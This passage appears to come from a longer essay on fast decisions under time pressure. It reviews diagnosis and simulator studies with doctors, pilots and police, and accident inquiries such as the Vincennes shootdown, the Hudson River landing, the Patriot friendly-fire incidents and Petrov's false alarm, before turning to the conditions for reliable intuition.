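Doctors at work can also put off part of the decision. Mason and colleagues cite interviews with 21 general practitioners who worked out of hours, often under time pressure and in unfamiliar places. The doctors described dealing with only the immediate problem and making sure the patient had reliable follow-up. Someone who has to type a single diagnosis can't do this, and neither can an approver who can only say yes or no.

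Researchers have interrupted doctors working on written cases, with little effect on accuracy. Monteiro interrupted doctors on half of their cases and found no loss of accuracy. Alajaji and colleagues ran three experiments with 42, 78 and 30 residents. They interrupted residents first with word puzzles, then with realistic requests, such as an intern asking for advice about another patient, and finally with these requests under time pressure. Interrupted residents were no less accurate. They took longer in all three experiments, but the difference was significant in only one. However, the researchers acknowledge that a message on a screen is much easier to deal with than a worried nurse and a patient who is getting worse.

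In most of these experiments, doctors also have to produce a diagnosis themselves, whereas an approver judges someone else's. Mason and colleagues cite a study in which 24 physicians saw cases with a suggested diagnosis and found it easier to accept a correct suggestion than to reject a wrong one. A similar study with 38 physicians found no such difference, and neither study put the physicians under time pressure.

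Finally, a wrong answer in an experiment hurts nobody. Hospital records cover decisions with real consequences, but they again make it hard to tell whether an error came from hurry or from a difficult case. Yee, in *Neuroradiology exam reading errors slow workflow*, reports that errors in reading brain and spine scans were associated with both busier shifts and longer reading times. The link with busier shifts may reflect hurrying, while the longer times probably mean that radiologists spent longer on the difficult scans and still got more of them wrong.

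The type of error may be a better clue. In about three-quarters of 254 errors, neuroradiologists overlooked something, and in the rest they saw it but misjudged what it was. They had been reading about six cases an hour when they overlooked something, compared with five when they misjudged it.

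## Simulator studies of pilots, warship crews, police and soldiers

Most of the doctors in the diagnosis experiments read facts already collected about a patient and typed an answer. In a simulator, people have to notice for themselves that something is wrong, and the situation keeps changing while they think. Researchers have used simulators to test pilots, warship crews and police officers, who may have only seconds to respond, and sometimes less than a second.

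### What simulators can and can't reproduce

A simulator provides realistic cues, such as a shaking control column or a blank display, and researchers can repeat the same emergency for every participant. Researchers often know the right response in advance. For a stall, in which the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle, the US Federal Aviation Administration recommends a fixed sequence of steps. Pilots disconnect the autopilot and the automatic throttle, push the nose down until the stall warning stops, level the wings and then add power as needed. The simulator logs every movement of the controls, so researchers can check which steps a pilot took, in what order and how quickly.

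Simulators can't reproduce real danger. In *Reasonableness and Reaction Time*, Blair, Pollock and colleagues (2011) had police officers exchange wax bullets with people playing suspects, and the officers hit their targets 88% of the time. The paper cites a review of 271 real police shootings in Philadelphia, in which officers missed 51% of the time. Fear is only part of the difference, because officers in real shootings may also be running, further away or in poor light. But fear seems to change what people perceive. In another study the paper cites, 80 officers described 113 real shootings, and 82% of the officers said sounds had seemed muffled and 51% reported tunnel vision.

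Real surprise is also hard to produce in a simulator, because participants expect something to go wrong. Researchers usually have to mislead them to surprise them.

### Familiar emergencies in unfamiliar forms

Airline pilots regularly practise emergencies in simulators, but often in the same form each time. In 2013, the NASA psychologist Steve Casner and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams tested how well this training carries over to emergencies that unfold differently. According to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), they tested 18 working Boeing 747 pilots in a realistic simulator. All 18 responded correctly every time when emergencies unfolded just as they had practised them, but they often struggled or made critical errors when the same kinds of emergency arose in circumstances they hadn't met in training.

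Geven's explanation was that standard drills don't let pilots practise recognising an emergency in its different forms. A pilot who knows that the next exercise is an engine failure only has to carry out the procedure, but in a real flight the pilot first has to work out that the engine has failed.

This is strong evidence that pilots can know a procedure perfectly and still fail to use it when they need it. It doesn't show how much of the trouble came from surprise, because the unfamiliar versions may also have been harder to handle. To separate the effects of surprise and difficulty, researchers have to give pilots the same emergency with and without warning.

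### Starting to act and choosing the right action

Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017), in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, tested how surprise affected 20 airline pilots, who averaged about 7,000 flying hours. The pilots were first briefed on the stall procedure and practised recovering from eight dangerous situations, four of them stalls. They then faced the same stall twice, without knowing that the test had begun. A sudden tailwind cut their airspeed by 75 knots in five seconds, while the simulator adjusted the controls without warning to raise the nose.

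In one flight, the researchers told the pilots that they would stall when they crossed a landmark. In the other, the pilots believed that the stall exercises were over and that they were about to judge illusions of movement. Just as the stall began, the researchers asked them to rate how sick they felt on a scale next to the throttle, which took their eyes off the instruments. Half the pilots had the surprise stall first.

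| | Expected stall | Surprise stall |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to first response | 2.0 seconds | 4.1 seconds |
| Disconnected the automatic throttle early | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Began by pushing the nose down | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Kept the nose down firmly and long enough | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Used the trim control to help | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Average height lost | 1,508 feet | 1,693 feet |

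When surprised, 14 pilots met fewer of the four criteria and none met more. One pilot said he "had to think for a moment and regain control". Another said he had a different mental image of the task and had to switch.

The pilots were both slower and less accurate when surprised, unlike in a speed-accuracy trade-off, where slower responses are more accurate. In the evidence accumulation model, this looks like a fall in drift rather than a lower threshold, as if the pilots got less information from the same instruments because they were expecting something else. Surprise therefore also leaves less time to decide, so someone who has ten seconds to respond and loses two to surprise has to decide in eight.

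Some of the delay probably came from pilots looking away at the sickness scale, and the delay may have caused some of the errors. The researchers set up the stall so that one wing would drop if the pilot didn't act. A pilot who started late was more likely to find the aircraft already rolling, and might then try to level the wings before pushing the nose down. One pilot who had met all four criteria in the expected stall did these two things at the same time in the surprise stall.

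All 20 pilots still recovered safely, and the recovery itself took about 22 seconds in both conditions. Most began with the wrong action, or with several at once, but corrected themselves in time. At a lower altitude, they might have had less room to do so.

Even when they expected the stall, the pilots together met only 46 of the 80 criteria, and when it surprised them they met 20. Landman and colleagues acknowledge that the practice session was short and say fully proficient pilots might have coped better with the surprise.

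A study for the Federal Aviation Administration casts some doubt on that. A researcher told the Flight Safety Foundation that 40 airline pilots trained on simulated stalls until they were proficient before they took the test. According to *Evaluation of Stall Models for Training*, fewer than a quarter strictly followed the procedure when a stall surprised them, and fewer than half kept the nose down until the warning stopped. But as Landman and colleagues point out, the study had no expected stall for comparison, so some of these pilots might have departed from the procedure even if they had expected the stall.

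General flying experience seems to help pilots recognize situations. In 1992, Stokes, Kemper and Marsh compared how expert and novice pilots made flight decisions under time stress in a desktop simulation. The experts picked out more of the relevant cues and were more likely to act on the first option they thought of. This fits the recognition-primed decision model, although the first option can still be wrong.

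The surprise experiment may be relevant to approvers too. The researchers misled the pilots about what the next few minutes would involve, and approvers also form expectations from the proposals they read. An approver who reads that a request is routine maintenance may take longer to notice that it would delete a customer's records, and may check the wrong things first.

### Startle, surprise and urgency

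Surprise is a mismatch between what people expect and what they observe, while startle is an involuntary reaction to something sudden and intense, such as a loud bang. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle, and surprise* (Diarra, Marchitto and colleagues, 2023) reports that startle can disrupt simple movements for about three seconds and complex ones for up to ten. It can also impair thinking for 30 to 60 seconds, which could cover an entire one-minute decision. But surprise appears to be more common. A search of US aviation incident reports from 1994 to 2013 found 902 that mentioned surprise and 134 that mentioned startle.

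*Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* (Chen, Landman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that seems to contradict the finding that surprise does harm. Twenty-six professional pilots flew eight short scenarios. In some, an engine failed, lightning struck or the main display went blank, and in two nothing unusual happened. As they flew, the pilots heard a number every two and a half seconds and clicked a button once if it was odd and twice if it was even. Slower clicks suggested that the event had left them less attention to spare.

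Pilots who were more startled clicked more slowly, by about 49 milliseconds for each extra point on a five-point startle scale. Going from the bottom of the scale to the top would add only about a fifth of a second, compared with the two extra seconds that surprised pilots took to respond to the stall. Surprise had no significant separate effect on clicking speed. Controlling a damaged aircraft had a larger effect than startle. When an engine failed, pilots took about a quarter of a second longer per number than in a normal take-off, even after the researchers adjusted for startle and surprise, and their accuracy fell 26 percentage points from its level on the runway.

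These results are compatible with those of the stall experiment because a pilot could sort odd numbers from even ones quickly without understanding what had happened to the aircraft, and still choose the wrong procedure. Chen and colleagues also suggest that their events may have been too simple to require much rethinking. Pilots with more flying hours slowed down less, but they were also older, so the effects of age and experience are hard to separate.

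Other results are mixed. Peng, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of unexpected event urgency and flight scenario familiarity on pilot trainees*, cite two studies. In one, pilots who met an unexpected engine failure had a lower landing rate than those who expected it. The other found no significant difference between expected and unexpected events.

Their own experiments tested the effect of urgency. In the first, 27 trainees with about 240 flying hours each flew a simulated single-engine plane. In one flight, some instruments failed and the trainees had to use backups. In the other, the plane stalled and they had to act immediately. Their deviations from the assigned heading, altitude and speed added up to 7.3% with the stall and 6.4% with the instrument failure. In the second experiment, 25 trainees flew a less familiar twin-engine plane. An engine failure made their flying much less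 accurate, but an instrument failure had little effect compared with a normal flight.

It's hard to tell from these experiments how much urgency impairs judgement, because a stall or a dead engine pushes a plane off course whatever the pilot does. Peng and colleagues conclude that familiarity with the plane protects pilots against urgent events. This is plausible, but the two experiments also used different emergencies, and the one in the twin-engine plane may have been more severe.

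### Warship crews

The US Navy set up a large research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) after two disasters in the Persian Gulf. In 1987, the crew of the *Stark* failed to defend their ship against missiles from an Iraqi jet, and in 1988 the crew of the *Vincennes* shot down an airliner. According to McCarthy, Johnston and Paris, in *Toward Development of a Tactical Decision Making Under Stress Integrated Trainer*, the incidents drew attention to how complex it is to perform in conditions such as air warfare. Crews needed to get better at telling attackers from harmless aircraft, because making them quicker or slower to shoot would have reduced one kind of error but made the other more common.

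Researchers in the programme built a simulated combat information center, the room where a warship's crew tracks nearby aircraft and decides how to respond. Teams had to identify aircraft and deal with threats while the researchers varied the workload and how ambiguous the information was. The software recorded each person's actions. One aim was to measure how much performance declined as the work got harder.

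The programme is better known for testing ways to help crews. In one experiment, Elliot Entin and Daniel Serfaty trained teams to change how they worked together as pressure increased, for instance by passing on information before anyone asked for it. The trained teams improved and outperformed an untrained comparison group. Volunteering information is sensible when time is short, because questions and answers take up time that a team could spend deciding.

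In *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making*, Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly describe another part of the programme, the design of a decision support system for tactical commanders. The designers drew on the recognition-primed decision model and tried to present information in a way that matched how commanders already thought. Klein and colleagues had predicted in 1988 that such aids would help. Overall, the programme's experiments found that training and decision support could each improve team performance.

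These experiments compared what teams did in the simulator. The interviews with Aegis officers described earlier also came from the programme, but they rely on the officers' memories and don't show how many of the diagnoses were correct.

The experiments with training and decision aids don't show how much harm time pressure does by itself either. A crew tracking twice as many aircraft has less time for each, but also more to remember and more messages to deal with. If training helps such a crew, the reason may be better communication rather than faster decisions.

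### Shooting or holding fire in under a second

A police officer aiming a gun at a suspect is in a similar position to an approver, because the shot is ready and the officer only has to permit or refuse it. The officer can wrongly approve by shooting someone harmless, or wrongly refuse by not shooting an attacker. An officer who runs out of time has refused by default, and an attacker may then shoot.

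Blair and colleagues measured how little time an officer has to react when an armed suspect decides to shoot. They recruited 24 participants from a tactical police training class, nearly all of them serving officers and most from SWAT teams. In ten classrooms of an abandoned school, each officer faced suspects played mostly by students. The suspect stood ten feet away with a gun pointed at the floor or at their own head, while the officer aimed a gun at them and ordered them to drop theirs. The researchers had told a fifth of the suspects to surrender and the rest to try to shoot the officer at a moment of their choosing.

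In the 159 exchanges the researchers could time from video, the suspects fired on average 0.38 seconds after they started to move, and the officers fired 0.39 seconds after the same movement. The suspect fired first in 49% of the exchanges, the officer in 39%, and they fired at the same time in the other 12%. When the officer fired first, it was by less than 0.2 seconds, so the suspect would probably still have got a shot off.

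The officers lost so often because the suspects had already decided what to do, while the officers had to see the movement, interpret it and choose a response. Blair and colleagues cite an experiment in which people raced to press three buttons. Those who reacted to an opponent moved 21 milliseconds faster than those who went first, but took more than 200 milliseconds to start.

Blair and colleagues consider their figures a best case because the officers were highly trained, knew that the suspect had a gun, and worked in good light with only one suspect in the room. But the study doesn't show how accurately the officers decided, because the researchers analysed only the encounters in which the suspect had been told to shoot. They give no rate for officers shooting people who were surrendering. An officer could win every exchange by firing before the suspect moved, but would then also shoot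 everyone who was about to surrender. Four-fifths of the suspects in this experiment were attackers, so always firing would have looked far more accurate than on the street.

When the decision to shoot is slightly harder, officers take longer, and some shoot when they shouldn't or fail to shoot when they should. Blair and colleagues describe experiments by Lewinski and Hudson with police in Tempe, Arizona. Officers who only had to fire as soon as a light came on took 0.31 seconds: 0.23 to process the signal and 0.08 to pull the trigger. When they had to take in several rows of lights to decide whether to shoot, they took 0.56 seconds. In a task of this kind, 9% of officers shot when they shouldn't have and 4% didn't shoot when they should have. These are shares of officers, not shots, so they don't give an error rate per decision. Because the errors came with slower responses, they were caused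 by the harder task and not by extra haste.

Other experiments do link speed itself to shooting the wrong person. Kyle Wilson and colleagues (2015) ran two small experiments in which people with infrared guns met actors playing friends or enemies. Participants who fired faster at enemies were more likely to shoot friends by mistake. When a larger share of the people they met were enemies, participants fired faster and shot more friends. The evidence accumulation model produces this pattern when its starting point moves towards the more common answer.

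Imposed deadlines also increase errors. In 2002, Joshua Correll and colleagues studied a video game in which students had to shoot armed men and spare unarmed ones. They allowed 850 milliseconds for each decision in one experiment and 630 in the next, and the students with less time made more errors.

Those participants were students. Correll and colleagues found in 2007 that police officers were both faster and more accurate at the same game than civilians from their community. Both groups responded more slowly to targets that went against a racial stereotype (unarmed black men and armed white men). But the civilians also needed less evidence to shoot a black man than a white man, while the officers needed about the same for both. Training may therefore help people keep a consistent threshold even when a bias still affects how quickly they process what they see. The study used a game, though,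 so it doesn't show that officers would be equally consistent on patrol.

### How far rehearsal protects people

The studies of pilots and police suggest that trained people can carry out a rehearsed response quickly, but get slower and make more mistakes when they first have to work out what is happening. The 747 pilots performed perfectly in familiar drills and struggled in unfamiliar versions. Police took almost twice as long to fire when they had to interpret several lights as when they had to react to one. The Navy's experiments support this pattern less clearly, because workload and ambiguity affect both the diagnosis and the response.

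The stall experiment complicates this. Its pilots had practised stall recovery minutes earlier, so the emergency was familiar, but most still began with the wrong action when a stall came without warning. Rehearsing a response doesn't ensure that people will start it correctly if they have only used it when they expected the emergency. All the pilots recovered, however, so a rehearsed skill can be good enough even when people carry it out badly.

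Rehearsal also can't make up for having less time than a person needs to see and react, even when no diagnosis is needed. The tactical officers knew exactly what an attack would look like and what to do about it, but they fired first in only 39% of the exchanges.

Pilots also can't practise for every possible emergency. Hancock, Cruit and colleagues (2022) argue in *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events* that modern aircraft can get into too many states for checklists to cover them all. Some events will therefore always require people to solve a problem they haven't seen before.

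This affects even simple yes-or-no decisions. Pilots who notice a problem during take-off have to decide almost immediately whether to stop or continue. Aviation Week's *Handling Surprises In The Real World* explains that they mostly practise this decision with engine failures, and that the official performance figures are also based mainly on engine failures. A tyre that fails at high speed can produce sensations that a pilot has never experienced, and the pilot has to work out what has failed before the practice is of any use.

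## Accident inquiries and near-disasters

Accident inquiries cover decisions that people made with lives at stake, a condition simulators can't reproduce. Aircraft and warships carry recorders, so investigators can often compare what a crew believed with what their instruments showed. Three of the four cases below come from official inquiries. The fourth, a Soviet false alarm in 1983, rests mostly on what one man said years later.

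### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing about 290 people. They were fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. According to the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), the captain, Will Rogers, learned of a possible threat about three minutes and 40 seconds before he decided to fire. The ship's own system recorded the airliner's height throughout:

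| Time before firing | Event | Recorded height |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | Radar detects an aircraft leaving Bandar Abbas | 900 feet |
| 4 minutes | An operator reports a signal used by Iranian F-14 fighters | about 6,000 feet |
| 3 minutes | An officer says it may be an airliner, and Rogers raises a hand to acknowledge this | about 8,000 feet |
| 2 minutes | The aircraft comes within 20 nautical miles, where Rogers had planned to fire, but he waits | about 10,000 feet |
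| 20 to 30 seconds | Rogers starts to hear that the aircraft is descending | about 12,000 feet |
| 0 | Rogers turns the firing key | about 12,500 feet |

The F-14 report came from a mistake with the equipment that signals aircraft to identify themselves. An operator selected the airliner as it took off, but left the equipment pointed at the airport for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. The equipment probably picked up a reply from a military plane on the ground. That reply appeared only once, but most of the crew kept treating the aircraft as an F-14.

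Rogers had other reasons for suspicion. Iran had just moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, and there had been intelligence warnings of an attack around the 4 July holiday. The aircraft was heading for his ship and had not responded to repeated warnings. It was also about three miles from the centre of its air corridor, and airliners usually flew along the centre. A sailor checked the flight schedule but didn't find the flight. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* attributes this partly to the dark room, a time-zone difference and the flight's late departure.

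The officer who reported the descent had a console that should have shown a climb. Rogers's main adviser on air defence also had a console, but he passed the report on without checking it. "I had no reason to doubt them", he said of the people who gave him the report.

Waiting would have been dangerous if the aircraft had been hostile, because it was covering more than six miles a minute. After another minute, Rogers might have seen it level off at its assigned height of 14,000 feet, but an attacker would have been only about five miles away by then. The large screens Rogers was watching couldn't display height in real time, but a glance at the adviser's console would have taken a few seconds and shown that the aircraft was climbing.

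Shortly before the launch, the officer who had to select a weapon pressed the wrong button five times in response to the system's prompt before he pressed the right one. He was inexperienced in that post, so hurry may not be the only explanation.

### Rival explanations of the Vincennes error

The senior officers who reviewed the investigation disagreed about how much the false report of a descent mattered. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought it might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it was decisive, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles away could still attack. Both thought Rogers had acted reasonably on the information he had.

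Navy medical experts suggested that the report itself resulted from "scenario fulfillment", meaning that the officer was so sure an F-14 was attacking that he unconsciously distorted the data to fit. The investigators also considered a simpler explanation, that he had read out the shrinking distance and others took it for the height, or that he had mixed up the two figures himself.

Rogers later argued that the crew had confused two aircraft because of a change in track numbers, and Kristen Dotterway's thesis, *Systematic analysis of complex dynamic systems* (1992), supports him. The *Vincennes* first tracked the airliner as number 4474. The ship's system then switched to 4131, the number used by a nearby American frigate, the *Sides*. About three minutes later, a British warship used 4474 for a friendly strike aircraft more than 100 miles away. Anyone on the *Vincennes* who then entered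 4474 would have seen information about the strike aircraft instead of the airliner.

The investigation's log gives this theory some support. One operator called up 4474 for five seconds, when that plane was flying at 448 knots. Two crew members later remembered the airliner flying at 445 and 450 knots, though its real speed was about 380. But 4474 disappeared from the system about 40 seconds after the operator called it up, apparently before Rogers heard about any descent.

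Klein, in *Sources of Power* (1998), also gives weight to the confusion over track numbers. In his account, Rogers considered whether the aircraft was an airliner or an attacker, and found that an attacker fitted the reports better. On this reading, Rogers reasoned sensibly from false information. According to the scenario fulfilment explanation, a crew member's expectations created that false information. Both explanations could be true, since they concern different people.

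The captain of the *Sides*, David Carlson, was watching the same aircraft. He noted that it was at 11,000 feet, would not pass close to his ship and was giving off no radar signals, and he turned his attention elsewhere. The U.S. Naval Institute reports that he thought the track had not behaved like a combat aircraft. Carlson's decision was easier because he wasn't in a gunfight and the aircraft wasn't heading for him. Still, his judgement shows that an experienced officer could read the situation correctly in the time available.

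Without the recordings, investigators might never have learned that the airliner was climbing. Several crew members remembered it at 7,800 feet around the time of the launch, but it had climbed past that height minutes earlier and fell past it about half a minute after the missiles hit. The investigators traced one of the memories to the fall. Crowe's first public account also had the airliner diving, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. Interview studies risk similar errors because they often have no recording to check memories against.

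### US Airways Flight 1549, 2009

On 15 January 2009, US Airways Flight 1549 hit a flock of geese about two minutes after it left LaGuardia Airport in New York. Both engines lost almost all their thrust at about 2,800 feet. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, used the cockpit recordings to reconstruct what followed. The times in this list, from the NTSB's *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010), run from the impact:

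- After 12 seconds, the captain, Chesley Sullenberger, took over the controls from the first officer.
- After 22 seconds, he began a radio call to say they were turning back towards LaGuardia.
- After about a minute, he turned down a runway there and said they might end up in the Hudson River.
- After about 95 seconds, he asked about Teterboro, an airport in New Jersey.
- After two and a quarter minutes, he said they were going to be in the Hudson.
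- After about three and a half minutes, they landed on the water.

All 155 people on board survived, five of them with serious injuries.

The investigators then had pilots try to reach a runway in a simulator. They discarded five of the 20 attempts because of poor data or malfunctions. In eight of the other 15, the pilot turned immediately and landed safely. Five of seven attempts succeeded at LaGuardia's runway 13, two of six at its runway 22, and one of two at Teterboro. In one run, the pilot waited 35 seconds before returning to runway 13 and did not make it.

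The immediate turns show that the aircraft could have glided to a runway, but not that a crew could have got it there, because the simulator pilots had been fully briefed and knew what would happen and what to do. Sullenberger had to notice the loss of thrust, find out how bad it was and compare places to land. A fair test has to include the time this takes, because the aircraft loses height while the crew think. The airline's checklist gives an average descent of 1,600 feet a minute in a glide, so 35 seconds would use up more than 900 feet, about a third of the height the crew had.

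If anything, a 35-second delay seems short, since the real crew took about a minute to rule out LaGuardia. The failed run is weak evidence by itself, because two of the seven attempts to reach the same runway without a delay also failed. The lost height is better evidence that the delay mattered.

Sullenberger also had a good reason to prefer the river even if he might have reached the airport. He called a return to LaGuardia an "irrevocable choice", because it would have left nowhere else to land if he fell short. If a failed return would kill nearly everyone, turning back makes sense only when the chance of reaching the runway is higher than a passenger's chance of surviving a water landing. In the trials, briefed pilots who turned at once had the best success rate, 71%. A crash in Manhattan could also have killed people on the ground.

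The longer the crew spent finding out whether the engines would restart, the more height they lost. Their checklist was written for a failure above 20,000 feet, and they completed only about a third of it. The first officer spent 30 to 40 seconds trying to restart the engines because he didn't know how badly damaged they were. Sullenberger had already started the auxiliary power unit, a small engine that supplies electricity, without waiting for the checklist. The crew never reached that step in the checklist, and the NTSB considers his early start critical because it kept the aircraft's stall protection working.

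The crew's decisions were good, but their flying suffered. Sullenberger thought he had kept a safe speed, but the flight recorder showed he was 15 to 19 knots below the recommended minimum over the last 200 feet. The low speed contributed to a hard landing and fuselage damage, and the NTSB attributes it partly to stress and a heavy workload. Sullenberger said his attention had narrowed.

### Patriot batteries, 2003

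The Patriot crew who shot down the British Tornado had about one minute to decide whether to fire. The jet had just started to descend from about 18,000 feet towards its base in Kuwait, and its flight path now matched the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. The crew sent an electronic identification request, got no reply and fired.

The Tornado didn't reply because its identification system had a fault, probably a power failure that gave its crew no warning. The Ministry of Defence lists other problems that the Patriot crew could do little about within a minute. Their battery lacked the codes for a second form of identification. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery. The software's criteria for identifying a missile covered weapons from all over the world, but narrower criteria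 based on Iraq's known weapons would have been safer.

With more time, the software would probably have reclassified the jet, and the British inquiry thought a fuller picture of the airspace would also have helped. US Central Command found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but counted the rules among the causes.

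In a second incident, a Patriot battery shot down an American Navy pilot, Nathan White, as he returned to the aircraft carrier *Kitty Hawk*, The Register (2004) reports. This time, the system had classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. In a third incident, a Patriot battery mistakenly tracked an American fighter, whose pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and bombed its radar, according to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*.

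A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, examined all three incidents. It found that the Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that its operators had learned to trust the software. This approach suits a heavy missile attack, when most alarms are real, but in 30 days of war Patriot crews engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

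With so many friendly flights, even accurate software can raise mostly false alarms. If it misclassified one friendly flight in 1,000 as a missile, it would raise 41 false alarms and nine real ones, and an operator who trusted it would be wrong more than four times out of five. At one in 10,000, about two-thirds of the alarms would be real, but the operator would still shoot down about four friendly aircraft.

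The task force recommended giving operators more control, and it also wanted them to have better information. More control would help if they had that information. The crew that fired on the Tornado already had the power to hold fire, but they had little evidence that they should.

### Stanislav Petrov, 1983

On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the command centre for the satellites that warned the Soviet Union of American missile launches. Three weeks earlier, the Soviet military had shot down a Korean airliner, according to the National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov*. The system reported one launch, then four more.

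Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* draws on Petrov's interview with David Hoffman of the *Washington Post*. Petrov said that he and his colleagues were in shock for the first 15 seconds. By then, the system had alerted the general staff without waiting for him. He took under five minutes to judge that the warning was false.

Petrov knew that the system had flaws, and he later said that a real American attack would have used far more than five missiles. But he also spoke of "a funny feeling in my gut", and the magazine describes his judgement as largely a guess. He was right that the alarm was false. RFE/RL reports that a satellite had registered sunlight reflected off clouds as a launch, and that the software meant to filter out such reflections had failed.

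Ground radar could eventually have shown whether any missiles were coming, but waiting for it would have left Soviet leaders less time to respond to a real attack.

Nearly all the detail about what Petrov thought and did comes from Petrov himself. Hoffman's interview with him appeared in 1999, 16 years after the event. WGBH's *The Unsung Soviet Officer Who Averted Nuclear War* (2017) quotes another interview, from 2016. Peace Magazine says Russia's government had neither acknowledged nor denied the incident. The Navy checked the *Vincennes* crew's memories against recordings, but no public inquiry has done the same with Petrov's account.

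The false alarm is easier to believe than any exact account of Petrov's reasoning. It is also unclear how close the world came to war. His refusal to confirm the warning may have been very important, but the general staff already had the alert, and other people would have had to decide whether to launch a nuclear attack.

### How first impressions shaped later decisions

On the *Vincennes*, an early mistake affected how the crew treated later evidence. Once most of them believed they were facing an F-14, the suggestion that it might be an airliner had little effect, and nobody around Rogers checked the report that it was descending. Sullenberger, by contrast, announced a return to LaGuardia and gave it up within about 40 seconds. He could see how low and slow the aircraft was, which was good evidence against his first plan.

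An expert's expectations help only if they fit the case at hand. Petrov's knowledge of how a nuclear attack would probably look helped him reject a false warning. The crew of the *Vincennes* knew about the F-14s at Bandar Abbas and the warnings of an attack, and this knowledge contributed to their mistake. The warnings were reasonable grounds for caution, but they made a false identification easier to believe.

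The cases don't support a general rule about whether to trust instruments. The Patriot crew followed a wrong classification, which looks like automation bias, while Petrov was right to doubt his satellites. On the *Vincennes*, the system showed the correct altitude, but crew members reported it wrongly. The investigators concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the system.

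Both the *Vincennes* and Patriot crews also treated silence as a sign of an attack. An enemy might well stay silent, but so might a friendly pilot with broken equipment or a civilian pilot listening to another frequency. How much silence should count depends on how often harmless aircraft fail to answer, and neither crew had a good way of knowing that in the moment.

### Selection and hindsight in case histories

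Inquiries mostly follow disasters, so they leave out the many fast decisions that end well. More than 1,000 commercial flights a week crossed the Persian Gulf in 1988. The day before the *Vincennes* disaster, another American warship, the *Halsey*, warned away an Iranian F-14. If Rogers had held fire, his decision would probably be as little known as the *Halsey*'s.

Choosing cases by their outcome also makes it hard to identify causes. Suppose investigators examine ten disastrous decisions and find that the people were hurried in nine. To judge whether hurrying contributed, they also need to know how often people were hurried in decisions that went well. If that rate is also 90%, the ten cases give no reason to blame hurrying.

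Knowing the outcome makes some cues look more obvious than they were. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975 that people who know how an event turned out overestimate how likely that outcome had seemed beforehand. The words "possible COMAIR", short for commercial aircraft, now stand out as the warning Rogers should have followed up. At the time, he was directing a gun battle, his forward gun had jammed, and several people were telling him about an F-14.

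The outcome can also change how people judge the same decision. In experiments Jonathan Baron and John Hershey published in 1988, people rated a surgeon's decision to operate as worse when the patient died, even though the surgeon had known the same things in both cases. If many passengers had drowned in the Hudson, the successful simulator landings might have looked like proof that Sullenberger was wrong. Even after everyone survived, CBS News ran the headline "NTSB: Sully Could Have Made it Back to LaGuardia". According to MPR News' *A final look at Flight 1549* (2010), Airbus, which made the aircraft, told the inquiry that a return was technically feasible but that the pilots had made the right decision.

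The organisations behind these reports may also have an interest in the result. American officers investigated the *Vincennes*, and Crowe's review placed the main responsibility on Iran. The investigators also lacked the airliner's flight recorders, which only Iran could have provided. Their work is still valuable because they published data that contradicted both the crew and Crowe's own first account.

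Good fast decisions rarely leave such a detailed record. The Aegis commander who held fire when two Iranian fighters circled his ship is known mainly because researchers interviewed naval officers about difficult decisions. A fairer sample would include many cases like his, and others where someone held fire and an attack followed. The attack on the *Stark*, which killed 37 sailors, was one of these, and Rogers had it in mind when he fired.

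## When fast judgement is reliable and what improves it

Accident investigators judge a fast decision after they know how it turned out. It would be more useful to know in advance whose quick judgement to trust. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein tried to work this out together. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuition goes wrong, while Klein admired the intuition of experts such as fire commanders. In their 2009 paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, they reported that they had expected to disagree on many issues but agreed on most of them.

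### The two conditions for skilled intuition

Kahneman and Klein start from Herbert Simon's view that intuition is simply recognition. Something in the situation brings stored knowledge to mind, and that knowledge provides the answer. This can work only if the environment contains cues with a stable relationship to what happens next. The person must also have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

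Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit seem to have met both conditions. They could detect life-threatening infections in babies before blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers questioned them about particular cases and identified the signs they used. Some of these signs weren't yet in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at another hospital confirmed the findings, which the researchers used to train new staff.

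Stock traders don't meet the first condition, dependable cues. If public information reliably showed that a share was about to rise, its price would already have risen. But cues can be dependable without giving certainty. Practice improves a poker player's bets, even though good players still lose many hands.

Experts may also need to see the cues in their usual form. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe an experiment in which doctors diagnosed skin conditions from a photograph, a written list of the features in it, or the list followed by the photograph. Trainees did better if they read the list first, but dermatologists and family doctors did worse with the list. An experienced approver who sees only a summary of a request may likewise benefit less from their experience.

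### Why confidence is a poor guide

People can't easily tell whether a hunch comes from skill or from a mental shortcut. In the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could predict how they would do. Results from the training school showed that his predictions were almost worthless, but he felt just as sure about the next candidate.

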